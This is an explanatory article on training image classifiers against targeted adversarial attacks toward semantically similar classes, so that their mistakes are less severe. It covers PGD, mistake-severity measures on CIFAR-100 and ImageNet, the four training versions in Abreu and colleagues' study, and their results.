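# Adversarial training with attacks aimed at semantically similar classes

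## What are targeted attacks, adversarial training and mistake severity?

Adversarial training is a way to make an image classifier harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each image slightly to push the classifier toward a wrong answer, and the classifier learns from the altered image and its correct label. The usual algorithm can push toward any wrong answer, but Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022), in *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, aimed each alteration at a class close in meaning to the correct one. They wanted a network that would be more likely to mistake a bus for a truck than for a tree when it made an error. This near-target training (called "semantically targeted training" in their paper) builds on earlier work on attacking classifiers, training against those attacks, and grading the severity of mistakes.

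### Probabilities and loss

A classifier takes the pixel values *x* of an image and returns a score *z* for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that are positive and sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to lower a loss, which is a number that grows as the probabilities fit the correct label *y* less well. The standard loss is cross-entropy:

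$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$$

Suppose a network is shown a picture of a bus and assigns "bus" a probability of 0.70. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.36. If the probability were only 0.05, the loss would be 3.00.

*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) points out that cross-entropy is a local score, meaning that it depends only on the probability of the true class. If the remaining 0.30 in the example is split into 0.25 for "pickup truck" and 0.05 for "oak", swapping those two numbers leaves the loss at 0.36. Ordinary training therefore doesn't directly favor mild mistakes over severe ones. If a network ranks trucks above trees for a picture of a bus, it learned to do so from the images, because buses look more like trucks than like trees.

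### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to a natural one but that a model classifies wrongly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduce the subject in *Adversarial Training* with a picture in which a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda changes the prediction to "gibbon".

The perturbation budget ε defines "very close". The attacker may add any change δ whose size is at most ε. Two ways of measuring size are common. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change in a few pixels can count as much as a small change in many. Abreu and colleagues used the ℓ2 norm.

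The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of adversarial training. The attack holds the network's weights fixed and changes the image. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest. An untargeted attack moves the image a short distance α in that direction, up the loss on the true label *y*:

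$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(i)}, y)\Big)$$

A targeted attack names a wrong class *t* in advance and moves down the loss on that class:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(i)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(i)}, t)\Big)$$

The two formulas differ in the sign of the step and in the label inside the loss. If a step moves the image outside the ε-ball, the set of images within distance ε of the original, the projection Π returns it to the nearest point inside. For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips each pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε. For the ℓ2 norm, it shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. Steps under the ℓ2 norm also usually follow the gradient scaled to a fixed length, instead of the sign of the gradient.

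The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the score of class *k* is *p*<sub>k</sub>, minus 1 if *k* is the class named in the loss. The size of this derivative is the weight an attack puts on changing that score. For the bus picture above, an untargeted step puts weight 0.30 on lowering the bus score, 0.25 on raising the pickup-truck score and 0.05 on raising the oak score. The weight on "pickup truck" is five times the weight on "oak", although the attacker chose neither class. A targeted attack on "oak" instead puts weight 0.95 on raising the oak score, 0.70 on lowering the bus score and 0.25 on lowering the pickup-truck score. How far the scores actually move also depends on the network, because the attack can change only the pixels. Still, an untargeted attack tends to move the prediction toward classes to which the network already gives a relatively high probability. Where those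 are also the classes closest in meaning, it will often have much the same effect as an attack aimed at a similar class.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball. Mądry and colleagues tested it by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using the same gradients would not do much better.

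### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training puts the untargeted attack inside the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep the average loss low even under those changes. In practice, the program alternates between the two. For each batch of images, it freezes the weights, runs PGD for a set number of steps, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. This update makes the old attacks out of date, so the program computes new ones for the next batch.

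If the inner maximum is small for some image, no change within the budget can fool the network on that image. This assurance is the formula's appeal, but in practice it is only as good as the attack used to approximate the maximum. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday classes, was 46% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried.

Both halves of the objective use the loss on the true label *y*. That loss is the same whichever wrong class gains the probability, so it doesn't distinguish between mistaking a bus for a truck and mistaking it for a tree. Near-target training changes the inner step to minimize the loss on a chosen similar class instead of maximizing the loss on *y*.

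### Why grade mistakes, and by what scale

*Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that misidentifies something at the side of the road. Mistaking a lamppost for a tree matters little because neither moves, but mistaking a person for a tree may lead the car to plan as if nothing there could step into its path. An accuracy score counts both mistakes equally.

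Researchers usually take the penalties from a class hierarchy, because even 100 classes have 9,900 ordered pairs, too many to assign penalties to by hand. The hierarchy is a tree whose leaves are the classes and whose inner nodes are increasingly broad groups. The most common source is WordNet, a database of English words that links each noun to more general nouns, for example oak to tree and tree to plant. ImageNet, a photograph collection that much image classification research uses as a benchmark, took its classes from WordNet. WordNet's links do not form a strict tree, because some nouns have several parents. Hilfiker and colleagues counted 1,860 nodes and 1,937 links among ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes and the nouns above them. They kept one path to the root for each class, which left a tree of 1,816 nodes.

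The near-target study used CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset with a simpler hierarchy, created by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. It has 100 classes, each with 600 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each image has two labels, a fine class and one of 20 superclasses, and each superclass contains five fine classes. The "trees" superclass, for example, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. Vehicles are split between "vehicles 1" (bicycle, bus, motorcycle, pickup truck and train) and "vehicles 2" (lawn-mower, rocket, streetcar, tank and tractor). Some groupings are rough. For example, mushrooms are grouped with fruit and vegetables, though Krizhevsky concedes on the dataset's page that they are not really either.

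### Three measures on a small tree

Six of these classes are enough to show how the measures work. The example adds a "vehicles" node to join the two vehicle groups; CIFAR-100 itself has no level between its superclasses and the full set of classes.

```
thing (height 3)
├── vehicles (height 2)
│   ├── vehicles 1 (height 1): bus, pickup truck
│   └── vehicles 2 (height 1): streetcar, tractor
└── trees (height 1): maple, oak
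```

The lowest common ancestor of two classes is the most specific group that contains both. Its height is the number of steps down to its furthest leaf. A greater height means a worse mistake. Bertinetto and colleagues used this measure, which goes back to the papers that introduced ImageNet.

WordNet path similarity is the inverse of the length of the shortest path between two classes. The usual software counts the nodes on the path, including both ends, so a class compared with itself scores 1. A higher similarity means a milder mistake, so this scale runs opposite to height.

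The within-superclass share is the fraction of wrong predictions that fall within the correct superclass. Abreu and colleagues reported this share alongside the average path similarity of the wrong predictions.

| Prediction for a picture of a bus | Lowest common ancestor | Height | Path similarity | Correct superclass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pickup truck | vehicles 1 | 1 | 1/3 | yes |
| streetcar | vehicles | 2 | 1/5 | no |
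| oak | thing | 3 | 1/6 | no |

Suppose a classifier labels six of ten bus pictures correctly. It labels two of the others as pickup trucks, one as a streetcar and one as an oak. The mean height of the four mistakes is (1 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.75. Their mean path similarity is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/6)/4, or about 0.26, and the within-superclass share is 2/4, or 50%.

Replacing the oak with a second streetcar improves the mean height from 1.75 to 1.50. Path similarity barely rises, from 0.258 to 0.267, because the inverse compresses differences between distant classes. The within-superclass share stays at 50% because a streetcar, like an oak, is outside "vehicles 1". The real CIFAR-100 hierarchy has only two levels above the fine classes, so a mistake has height 1 if it stays in the superclass and height 2 if it leaves. The mean height is therefore 2 minus the within-superclass share, and the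 two measures hold the same information. A useful baseline for the share is about 4%, because a mistake drawn at random from the 99 wrong classes would land on one of the four siblings 4 times in 99.

Mistake severity is the average hierarchical distance over mistakes only. One can also average over every image, counting correct predictions as zero. For any classifier, this hierarchical distance over all images equals the error rate times the severity. In the example, it is 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7, or 7/10. The distinction matters because severity alone can improve when a weaker model makes many additional small mistakes.

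All these measures depend only on the top prediction, so they can miss how much probability a network places on classes similar to the correct one. Hilfiker and colleagues give the example of a picture of a tabby cat. One network correctly answered "tabby" and placed about 70% of its total probability on cats. Another wrongly answered "tiger cat" but placed about 83% on cats.

Distance in a class hierarchy measures closeness of meaning, which is not the same as harm. In WordNet, a person and a tree are both organisms, whereas a lamppost is an artifact. A WordNet score therefore treats mistaking a person for a tree as milder than mistaking a lamppost for a tree, although the first mistake is more dangerous when driving. In the CIFAR-100 hierarchy, mistaking a person for a tree and mistaking a bus for a tree are equally bad. Any safety claim based on these measures still needs evidence that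 closeness of meaning tracks harm.

### Severity as accuracy improved

Bertinetto and colleagues posted their paper in December 2019 and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020. They compared well-known ImageNet networks from several years. The error rate had fallen dramatically over that time, but the distribution of severity among the remaining mistakes, measured by the height of the lowest common ancestor, had barely changed. Random pairs of ImageNet pictures gave a substantially different distribution, so the networks were not simply guessing. Bertinetto and colleagues suspected that severity had changed so little partly because few modern training methods use the relations between classes.

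ImageNet's history fits this finding. The organisers of its annual competition at first scored entries by both hierarchical distance and plain error, but they dropped the hierarchical score from 2012 on because it ranked the entries in the same order. This is expected if severity is nearly constant, since the distance over all images is then the error rate multiplied by a fixed number.

Figures from November 2026 bring the comparison forward by a few years of network design. Hilfiker and colleagues ran ten classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and reported both the error rate and the hierarchical distance over all images. Dividing the second by the first gives the severity. Four of the ten span the range:

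| Classifier | Error rate | Distance over all images | Severity (mean height per mistake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 32.3% | 2.629 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 2.413 | 8.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.6% | 1.493 | 7.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 17.9% | 1.335 | 7.5 |

From the first row to the last, the error rate falls by 45% and the severity by 8%, so severity improves with accuracy, but slowly. How slowly depends partly on the scale. Bertinetto and colleagues advise reading height as a logarithm, because the number of classes under a node grows roughly exponentially with its height. On that reading, a difference of two-thirds of a level is not negligible. The designs of these ten classifiers date from 2016 to 2022, so the table does not cover the strongest systems of 2026.

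Some of the mistakes in such counts come from wrong or incomplete labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and 33.3% of the images showed objects of more than one class. One picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk. A classifier that answers "desk" is right, but its answer counts as confusing two unrelated objects. The problem is worst among hard images. On ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of pictures that an earlier model failed on, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) attributes 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models to images flagged as mislabeled. The effect looks smaller for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, because Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels raised the accuracy of conventionally trained models by at most 1.2%. Label noise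 probably explains only part of the flat trend.

Models trained on captions do not follow this pattern. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) measured severity for 75 models, 36 trained on class labels and 39 trained with the help of text. Its scale is, in effect, the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes under the lowest common ancestor. Accuracy explained 97% of the variance in severity among the label-trained models and 94% among the others, but only 17% across all 75. ResNet-50, trained on labels, reached 73.3% accuracy with a severity of 6.54, which corresponds to a common ancestor covering about 93 classes. A version of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, reached only 64.1% accuracy but had a lower severity of 6.17, or about 72 classes. Part of that gap may come from the extra, easier images that the less accurate model gets wrong.

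More recent papers also find that mistake severity doesn't always track accuracy. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a benchmark of species identification, grades wrong answers by how many taxonomic ranks they miss by. The model with the mildest mistakes ranked 12th of 18 on accuracy. The training method can also change severity without changing accuracy. On a dataset of aircraft photographs, *H²EDL* (2026) compares ordinary cross-entropy training with a method that builds the class hierarchy into the classifier. The two were indistinguishable in accuracy on the fine classes, but the predicted aircraft was from the right manufacturer in 46.2% of the hierarchical method's errors, against 38.9% for ordinary training.

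## How does training on attacks toward similar classes work?

Near-target training uses the same loop as ordinary adversarial training, except that each attack aims at a wrong class picked in advance. Abreu and colleagues, who developed the method, tried four versions that differ in the size of the attack, the attacked image's label, and what happens at the end of training.

### The training loop

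The first version repeats four steps for every batch of 100 images:

1. For each image *x* with correct label *y*, look up C(*y*), the five classes with the highest WordNet path similarity to *y*.
2. Draw one target *t* from the five at random, with equal chances.
3. Freeze the network's weights and run ten steps of targeted PGD to find the change δ* that most lowers the loss on *t* within the budget.
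4. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered image *x* + δ*, with *y* still as its label.

In symbols, the objective is:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)\big], \qquad \delta^* = \underset{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, t), \quad t \in C(y)$$

The network was a ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100 images with random crops and horizontal flips for variety. Training ran for 200 epochs (complete passes through the training images), so each image was paired with each of its five targets about 40 times. Each PGD step has length 2.5ε/10, a quarter of the budget. Ten steps can cover 2.5ε, more than the width of the ε-ball, so the attack can reach the edge of the ball and then move along it.

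Each class *y* shares its CIFAR-100 superclass with only four others, so at least one of the five targets in C(*y*) must come from another superclass. For "oak", at least one target is outside the tree superclass. At least a fifth of the attacks therefore aim at mistakes that count as severe under the within-superclass share.

Using WordNet to choose the five nearest classes is also somewhat arbitrary, because path similarity can only be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and several classes may tie for fifth place. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, note that the sorting algorithm decides such ties. They found repeated values mainly among distant classes, so ties should affect a list of the nearest five less than a list of the farthest five. They also warn that someone has to match each class name to the right WordNet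 entry by hand. In CIFAR-100, for example, "ray" means the fish.

### Separate goals for attacker and trainer

In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker tries to raise the loss on the true label and the trainer tries to lower it. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In near-target training, the attacker lowers the loss on *t*, and the trainer then lowers the loss on *y*. These goals are not opposites, because the same change can work against both. For example, a change to a bus picture that makes "oak" more probable at the expense of both "bus" and "pickup truck" is bad for the trainer and for an attacker who wants "pickup truck". Abreu and colleagues therefore call their problem bi-level, which means that the outer objective depends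 on the solution to an inner problem with its own objective.

The new objective gives up the assurance that made the min-max formula attractive. For any image and any weights,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

because δ* is only one of the changes that the maximum on the right takes into account. Ordinary adversarial training lowers the right-hand side, whereas near-target training lowers only the left-hand side. That can become small while some other change, perhaps one toward "oak", still fools the network.

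The weight update also becomes less exact. Changing the weights changes the best attack, so the full derivative of the outer loss has two terms:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta}\,\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}$$

Adversarial training programs normally compute only the first term and treat the attacked image as fixed. Mądry and colleagues justified this for the min-max problem using Danskin's theorem. When δ* maximizes the same loss that the trainer is lowering, small permitted shifts in δ* don't change that loss to first order, so the second term is zero. When δ* minimizes the loss on a different label, the second term may not be zero, so the usual update is an approximation.

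Robey and colleagues recommend separate goals for the attack and the training, because an image with a high cross-entropy loss is not necessarily one that the network gets wrong. Suppose that, with ten classes, an altered image leaves the true class at 0.11, one wrong class at 0.09 and the other eight at 0.10. The prediction is still correct, but the loss is 2.21. Another altered image gives the true class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The network gets this image wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes the loss would choose the first image and fail to cause an error. Robey and colleagues instead run a targeted attack on every wrong class and keep the one that raises a wrong class's score furthest relative to the true class's score. On CIFAR-100 this would take 99 attacks per image. Near-target training runs only one, toward a class chosen for its meaning, which may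 not be the class that the network is most easily made to predict.

### Why a small budget often misses the target

Abreu and colleagues started with a budget of ε = 1, following the usual idea that attacks should be invisible to people. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 32 × 32 positions. If those numbers run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 spread evenly allows each to change by about 0.018, or between four and five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. With this budget, targeted attacks succeeded less often than untargeted ones early in training.

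Part of the gap comes from how success is defined. An untrained network that guesses at random among 100 classes is wrong 99% of the time, so an untargeted attack on it almost always counts as a success. A targeted attack counts as a success only if the guess is the target class, which happens 1% of the time.

The other part is distance. To change the prediction from *y* to *t*, the attack has to close the gap between their scores. If the scores change roughly linearly near the image, the length of the change it needs is

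$$d_t \approx \frac{z_y - z_t}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_t)\|_2}$$

An untargeted attack can aim for whichever class is closest, while a targeted attack has to reach its assigned class. Suppose a network gives a picture of a bus probabilities of 0.7 for "bus", 0.2 for the target "pickup truck" and 0.1 for "oak", ignoring all other classes. The gap between two classes' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so "bus" leads "pickup truck" by 1.25 and "oak" by 1.95. If each unit of change to the picture closes a gap by 1, a budget of 1 reaches neither class and a budget of 2.5 reaches both. When the attack falls short, the network still classifies the picture as a bus, and the update amounts to training on a slightly noisy picture.

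Filus and Cruz-Duarte attacked three undefended ImageNet classifiers, aiming at either the most similar or the least similar class according to WordNet. Similar classes were easier to hit, but only when the attack was weak enough to fail often. On one of the three classifiers, EfficientNetV2-B0, a single-step attack hit the similar class for 27% of the images and the dissimilar one for 2%. PGD, a stronger, multi-step attack, hit either target for nearly all images.

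Adversarial training weakens a given attack in this sense because it flattens the loss around each image. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) reports that the squared length of the loss gradient on CIFAR-10 test images averaged 395 for an undefended network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one. If the gaps between scores also change more slowly as the image changes, the distances in the formula grow, and a perturbation budget that reaches every target on an ordinary network may be too small to do so on an adversarially trained one.

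Targeted attacks are weaker than untargeted ones, and there are several ways to compensate. Abreu and colleagues raised the budget to 2.5 for every image in their second version, five times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) used on the same dataset. *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024), a method for protecting all classes more equally, gives each class *k* its own budget, (λ + *r*<sub>k</sub>)ε, where λ is a constant and *r*<sub>k</sub> is the network's current accuracy on attacked images of that class. Classes on which the network withstands attacks better therefore get larger budgets. With λ = 0.5, a class at 70% accuracy gets 1.2ε and a class at 20% gets 0.7ε.

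An attack with a large budget can change what a person sees in a picture. Abreu and colleagues show a ship with a visible wheel added by the attack. The network classifies it as an automobile, which they consider understandable. If an attack can add a wheel to a ship, the label "ship" is no longer fully correct for the altered picture. The example illustrates budgets between 1.5 and 2.0, so the attacks used in training, at 2.5, could change pictures even more. It does not show how often this happened in the main experiment, because "ship" and "automobile" are classes in CIFAR-10 but not in CIFAR-100.

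### What the original label does

The original label has a second drawback, which is present at any budget. If the training label gives probability *q*<sub>k</sub> to class *k* (usually 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest), cross-entropy and its derivative take a more general form:

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

Training moves each score against its derivative, so the push on class *k* is *q*<sub>k</sub> − *p*<sub>k</sub>. A positive push raises the score and a negative push lowers it. For the bus picture, the pushes are:

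| Class | Probability | Push with the original label | Push with a split label |
|---|---|---|---|
| bus (true class) | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| pickup truck (target) | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| oak (distant class) | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With the original label, the update lowers the truck's score twice as strongly as the oak's. This imbalance grows as the attack succeeds. If the attack moves the probabilities to 0.25 for the bus, 0.70 for the truck and 0.05 for the oak, the update lowers the truck's score 14 times as strongly as the oak's. Near-target attacks with unchanged labels thus train the network to tell buses from trucks, but they never include a bus altered to look like an oak. Distant errors may stay as common as before while near errors become rarer, which would make the average remaining mistake more severe.

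Medi and colleagues used targeted attacks with the original label to get this resistance. Adversarial training protects some classes much better than others, so they aimed attacks at the wrong classes that the network predicted most often. In the supplement to their conference paper, Medi, Jung and Keuper (2025) compared this rule with drawing targets uniformly. On CIFAR-10, with one budget for all classes, ordinary adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 66.4% on its worst class. Targeted attacks raised this to 73.2% when aimed at frequent confusions and 73.8% with uniform targets, so aiming at confusions added nothing. With class-specific budgets, accuracy on the worst class under attack was 19.7% when aiming at confusions and 18.4% with uniform targets, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

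Training on attacks toward similar classes can also affect how a network handles attacks toward dissimilar ones, because all classes share the same weights. Wang and Zhang trained one CIFAR-10 network on one-step attacks aimed at the most probable wrong class and another on one-step attacks aimed at the least probable class. When they attacked both networks by aiming at the least probable class, the first was 80.1% accurate and the second only 70.7%. These accuracies come from a ten-class dataset and don't measure how severe the remaining errors were. They are still evidence that training against near targets can improve accuracy under attacks toward distant ones, which the gradient example alone would not suggest.

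### Splitting the label

In their third version, Abreu and colleagues labeled each attacked image with probability 0.5 on the true class and 0.5 on the target class. They said they did this because the perturbations were large. If an attack makes a bus look partly like a truck, a label that is half "truck" describes the image better than "bus" alone.

As the last column of the table above shows, the split label changes the push on the truck from −0.2 to +0.3 and the push on the bus from +0.3 to −0.2. The push on the oak stays at −0.1. The push on the truck turns negative once the truck's probability passes 0.5, so in the case where the attack had already moved the truck to 0.70 and the bus to 0.25, the split label lowers the truck's score and raises the bus's. The loss is lowest when the two classes share the probability equally and every other class has none.

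With the split label, the training loss for the first time depends on which wrong class receives the probability. For the bus picture, it is

$$-\tfrac12\log 0.7 - \tfrac12\log 0.2 \approx 0.98$$

Swapping the probabilities of the truck and the oak raises the loss to 1.33, but with the original label it would leave the loss unchanged. In the first two versions, knowledge about meaning affects only the choice of attack, but here it also affects what counts as a good answer.

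The target changes from one epoch to the next. Averaged over many epochs, the label for a bus gives 0.5 to "bus" and 0.1 to each of its five neighbours, so training still favours "bus" for an unaltered picture. Labels can spread probability like this without any attack, but the attack also alters the picture to resemble the neighbour that gets the other half of the label in that epoch.

The label only roughly matches the picture, because it is always split evenly between the two classes. The network gets a label that is half "pickup truck" even if the attack falls short and the image still looks like an ordinary bus, and one that is half "bus" even if the attack goes so far that the bus is hardly visible. A split that depended on how far the attack had moved the prediction would fit better, but none of the four versions uses one.

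Wang and Zhang also changed the labels in adversarial training, but in the opposite direction. Their method chooses both the image and the label to make the loss high. It moves a little probability from the true class, mostly to the classes the network rates least likely, and gives almost none to the most confusing class. Suppose the network gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to "bus", "pickup truck" and "oak" on the unaltered picture. With the settings Wang and Zhang used on CIFAR-10, their formula produces a label of about 0.90 for the bus, 0.001 for the truck and 0.10 for the oak. If the probabilities on the attacked picture are the same, the push is about +0.2 on the bus, −0.2 on the truck and zero on the oak, so training pushes the network away from the mild mistake (truck) but not from the severe one (oak).

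Their results also suggest a control that the near-target study lacks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with their one-step attacks and original labels was 43.4% accurate against a 20-step PGD attack. The adversarial labels raised this to 55.3%. But labels that spread half the probability evenly over all the wrong classes reached 53.3%, so most of the improvement came from softening the labels rather than from the choice of classes. All three figures may be too high, since attacks that maximize cross-entropy tend to overestimate robustness, as Robey and colleagues note. The split labels that Abreu and colleagues used likewise make the network less certain and direct the uncertainty toward similar classes. Training with half the probability spread evenly over all the wrong classes would separate the two effects.

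### Ending with ordinary training

The fourth version, staged training, uses near-target attacks with split labels for 200 epochs, then trains on unaltered images with their original labels for another 100. Abreu and colleagues added the second phase so that the network could again use non-robust features, which are patterns that help on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. They suspected that these features had helped keep their ordinarily trained network's mistakes relatively mild.

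| Version | Budget (ℓ2) | Label on attacked images | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low budget | 1 | original | 200 epochs |
| High budget | 2.5 | original | 200 epochs |
| High budget with split labels | 2.5 | 0.5 true, 0.5 target | 300 epochs |
| Staged training | 2.5 | 0.5 true, 0.5 target | 200 epochs, then 100 ordinary |

Of the four versions, only staged training made milder mistakes than ordinary training, and only on altered images. The first two versions differ only in budget, so a difference in their results would show the effect of a larger attack. The second and third differ in both the label and the length of training, so either could explain a difference. The last two have the same total length and differ only in the final 100 epochs. No version combines split labels with the small budget, so the results don't show whether the labels help when the attack barely changes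 the image.

### Other rules for choosing the target

Targeted attacks existed well before 2022, but many researchers preferred distant targets. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, aimed at the class that the network considers least likely for the image:

$$t = \underset{k}{\arg\min}\; p(k \mid x)$$

On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only make a model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" describes such errors as uninteresting and aims for errors such as mistaking a dog for an airplane. Near-target training is instead meant to make confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of sled dog, the typical error.

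The same three researchers used least-likely targets for training in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) to avoid a problem they called label leaking. A one-step untargeted attack uses the true label to compute the change to an image, and a network can learn to infer the label from that change. One ImageNet network that showed the effect was 77% accurate on clean images and 86% to 89% accurate on attacked ones. With least-likely targets, accuracy was 77% on clean images and 72% to 73% on attacked ones. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) cites their finding that the one-step attack with least-likely targets was the most effective choice for adversarial training on ImageNet.

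Wang and Zhang found that least-likely targets did not reliably fix the problem. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on these one-step attacks was 97.9% accurate against a one-step untargeted attack and 0% accurate against a seven-step one. Starting each attack from a random point near the image removed this false robustness. Near-target training could have the same problem because the true label determines the list C(*y*), so a change toward one of its classes gives a hint about *y*. The ten-step attack should reduce the risk, since Wang and Zhang list multi-step PGD as a known remedy.

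Wang and Zhang themselves aimed at the most confusing class, the wrong class with the highest probability:

$$t = \underset{k \ne y}{\arg\min}\; L(\theta, x, k)$$

An attack aimed at the most confusing class is almost as strong as an untargeted one. The researchers tested a network trained on such attacks, and its accuracy was 62.6% under the untargeted one-step attack, 63.9% under the attack on the most confusing class, and 80.1% under the attack on the least likely class. They suggest that a slight change can rarely turn an image into a visually very different class. Training on the stronger targeted attack also produced a more robust network. Under a seven-step attack, the network trained on most-confusing targets was 46.8% accurate, compared with 34.1% for the one trained on least-likely targets. Both were trained with random starts.

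The most confusing class is often similar in meaning to the true one, but it depends on the network and the picture, and it may change during training. For a picture of a bus in front of a forest, it could be "oak". The five WordNet neighbours of "bus" are the same for every picture of a bus and stay fixed throughout training. The two rules differ most where the network's confusions do not follow meaning, which is also where a method for reducing severe mistakes is most needed.

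Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Using Semantic Information*, chose one target class for a whole set of images. They computed a single change that pushes most of the images toward that class, then retrained the network on images with the change added. Using a single target suits cases where one particular error is dangerous. Their examples include malware classified as harmless and a yield sign mistaken for a sign that allows vehicles to pass.

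| Rule | Target for a picture of a bus | Source of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Near-target (Abreu and colleagues) | one of five neighbours, at random | WordNet |
| Far-target (Ma and colleagues) | one of 95 classes outside "vehicles 1", at random | dataset's superclasses |
| Most confusing (Wang and Zhang) | most probable wrong class | network, for each picture |
| Least likely (Kurakin and colleagues) | least probable class | network, for each picture |
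| Frequent confusions (Medi and colleagues) | a class that the network often predicts wrongly | network's error counts |
| Every class (Robey and colleagues) | all 99 wrong classes, keeping the most damaging attack | network, for each picture |
| One class for all images (Wang and colleagues) | the same class as for every other picture | researcher |

Far-target training is the closest counterpart to the near-target method. Ma and colleagues used it as a baseline, called ADV-T, for their own network design. They also trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 with ten-step targeted PGD, but drew each target uniformly from the 95 classes outside the true class's superclass.

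By the gradient argument, when training uses the original labels, far targets should serve the aim of milder mistakes better than near targets. A far-target attack raises the probability of a distant class and the update then lowers it, so the network is trained more against severe errors than mild ones. The drawback is that far-target attacks are weaker. Most of the 95 classes look nothing like a bus, and an attack that cannot get near its target gives the network little to learn from. Near targets are easier to reach, but with the original label the network learns to avoid the mild mistakes that the method is supposed to favour. The split label removes that conflict because it doesn't treat the near class as entirely wrong.

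## Did it make the errors less severe?

Staged training had an advantage over ordinary training only on heavily degraded images. Abreu and colleagues compared six networks. Four used different versions of near-target training, one used ordinary training, and one used ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 1. They attacked all six with increasing budgets and tested three of them on photographs with added blur, noise and similar defects. Both tests scored only the images that a network got wrong. A network can improve this score by making more mistakes, so the rankings alone don't show whether staged training helped.

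### Mistakes under attack

The first test used untargeted PGD attacks under the ℓ2 norm. These attacks can cause any misclassification, so the scores show which wrong classes each network tends to predict. Abreu and colleagues computed the within-superclass share and the mean path similarity at each budget. They focused mainly on budgets between 1.5 and 2.0, which they treated as a stand-in for the imperfect conditions a robot might meet in use.

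| Network | Clean images | Heavily attacked images (ε from 1.5 to 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | mildest mistakes of the six | milder than all except staged training |
| Adversarial training | considerably worse than ordinary training | still considerably worse |
| Near-target, low budget | no improvement | no improvement |
| Near-target, high budget | no improvement | no improvement |
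| Near-target, high budget, split labels | slight gain from the labels, still behind ordinary training | the same |
| Staged training | behind ordinary training | mildest mistakes of the six |

The paper plots the scores as curves and describes the gaps in words instead of numbers. The two measures gave almost identical trends. This agreement adds little evidence, because both measures are calculated from the same wrong predictions and a maple is closer to an oak than a bus is on both.

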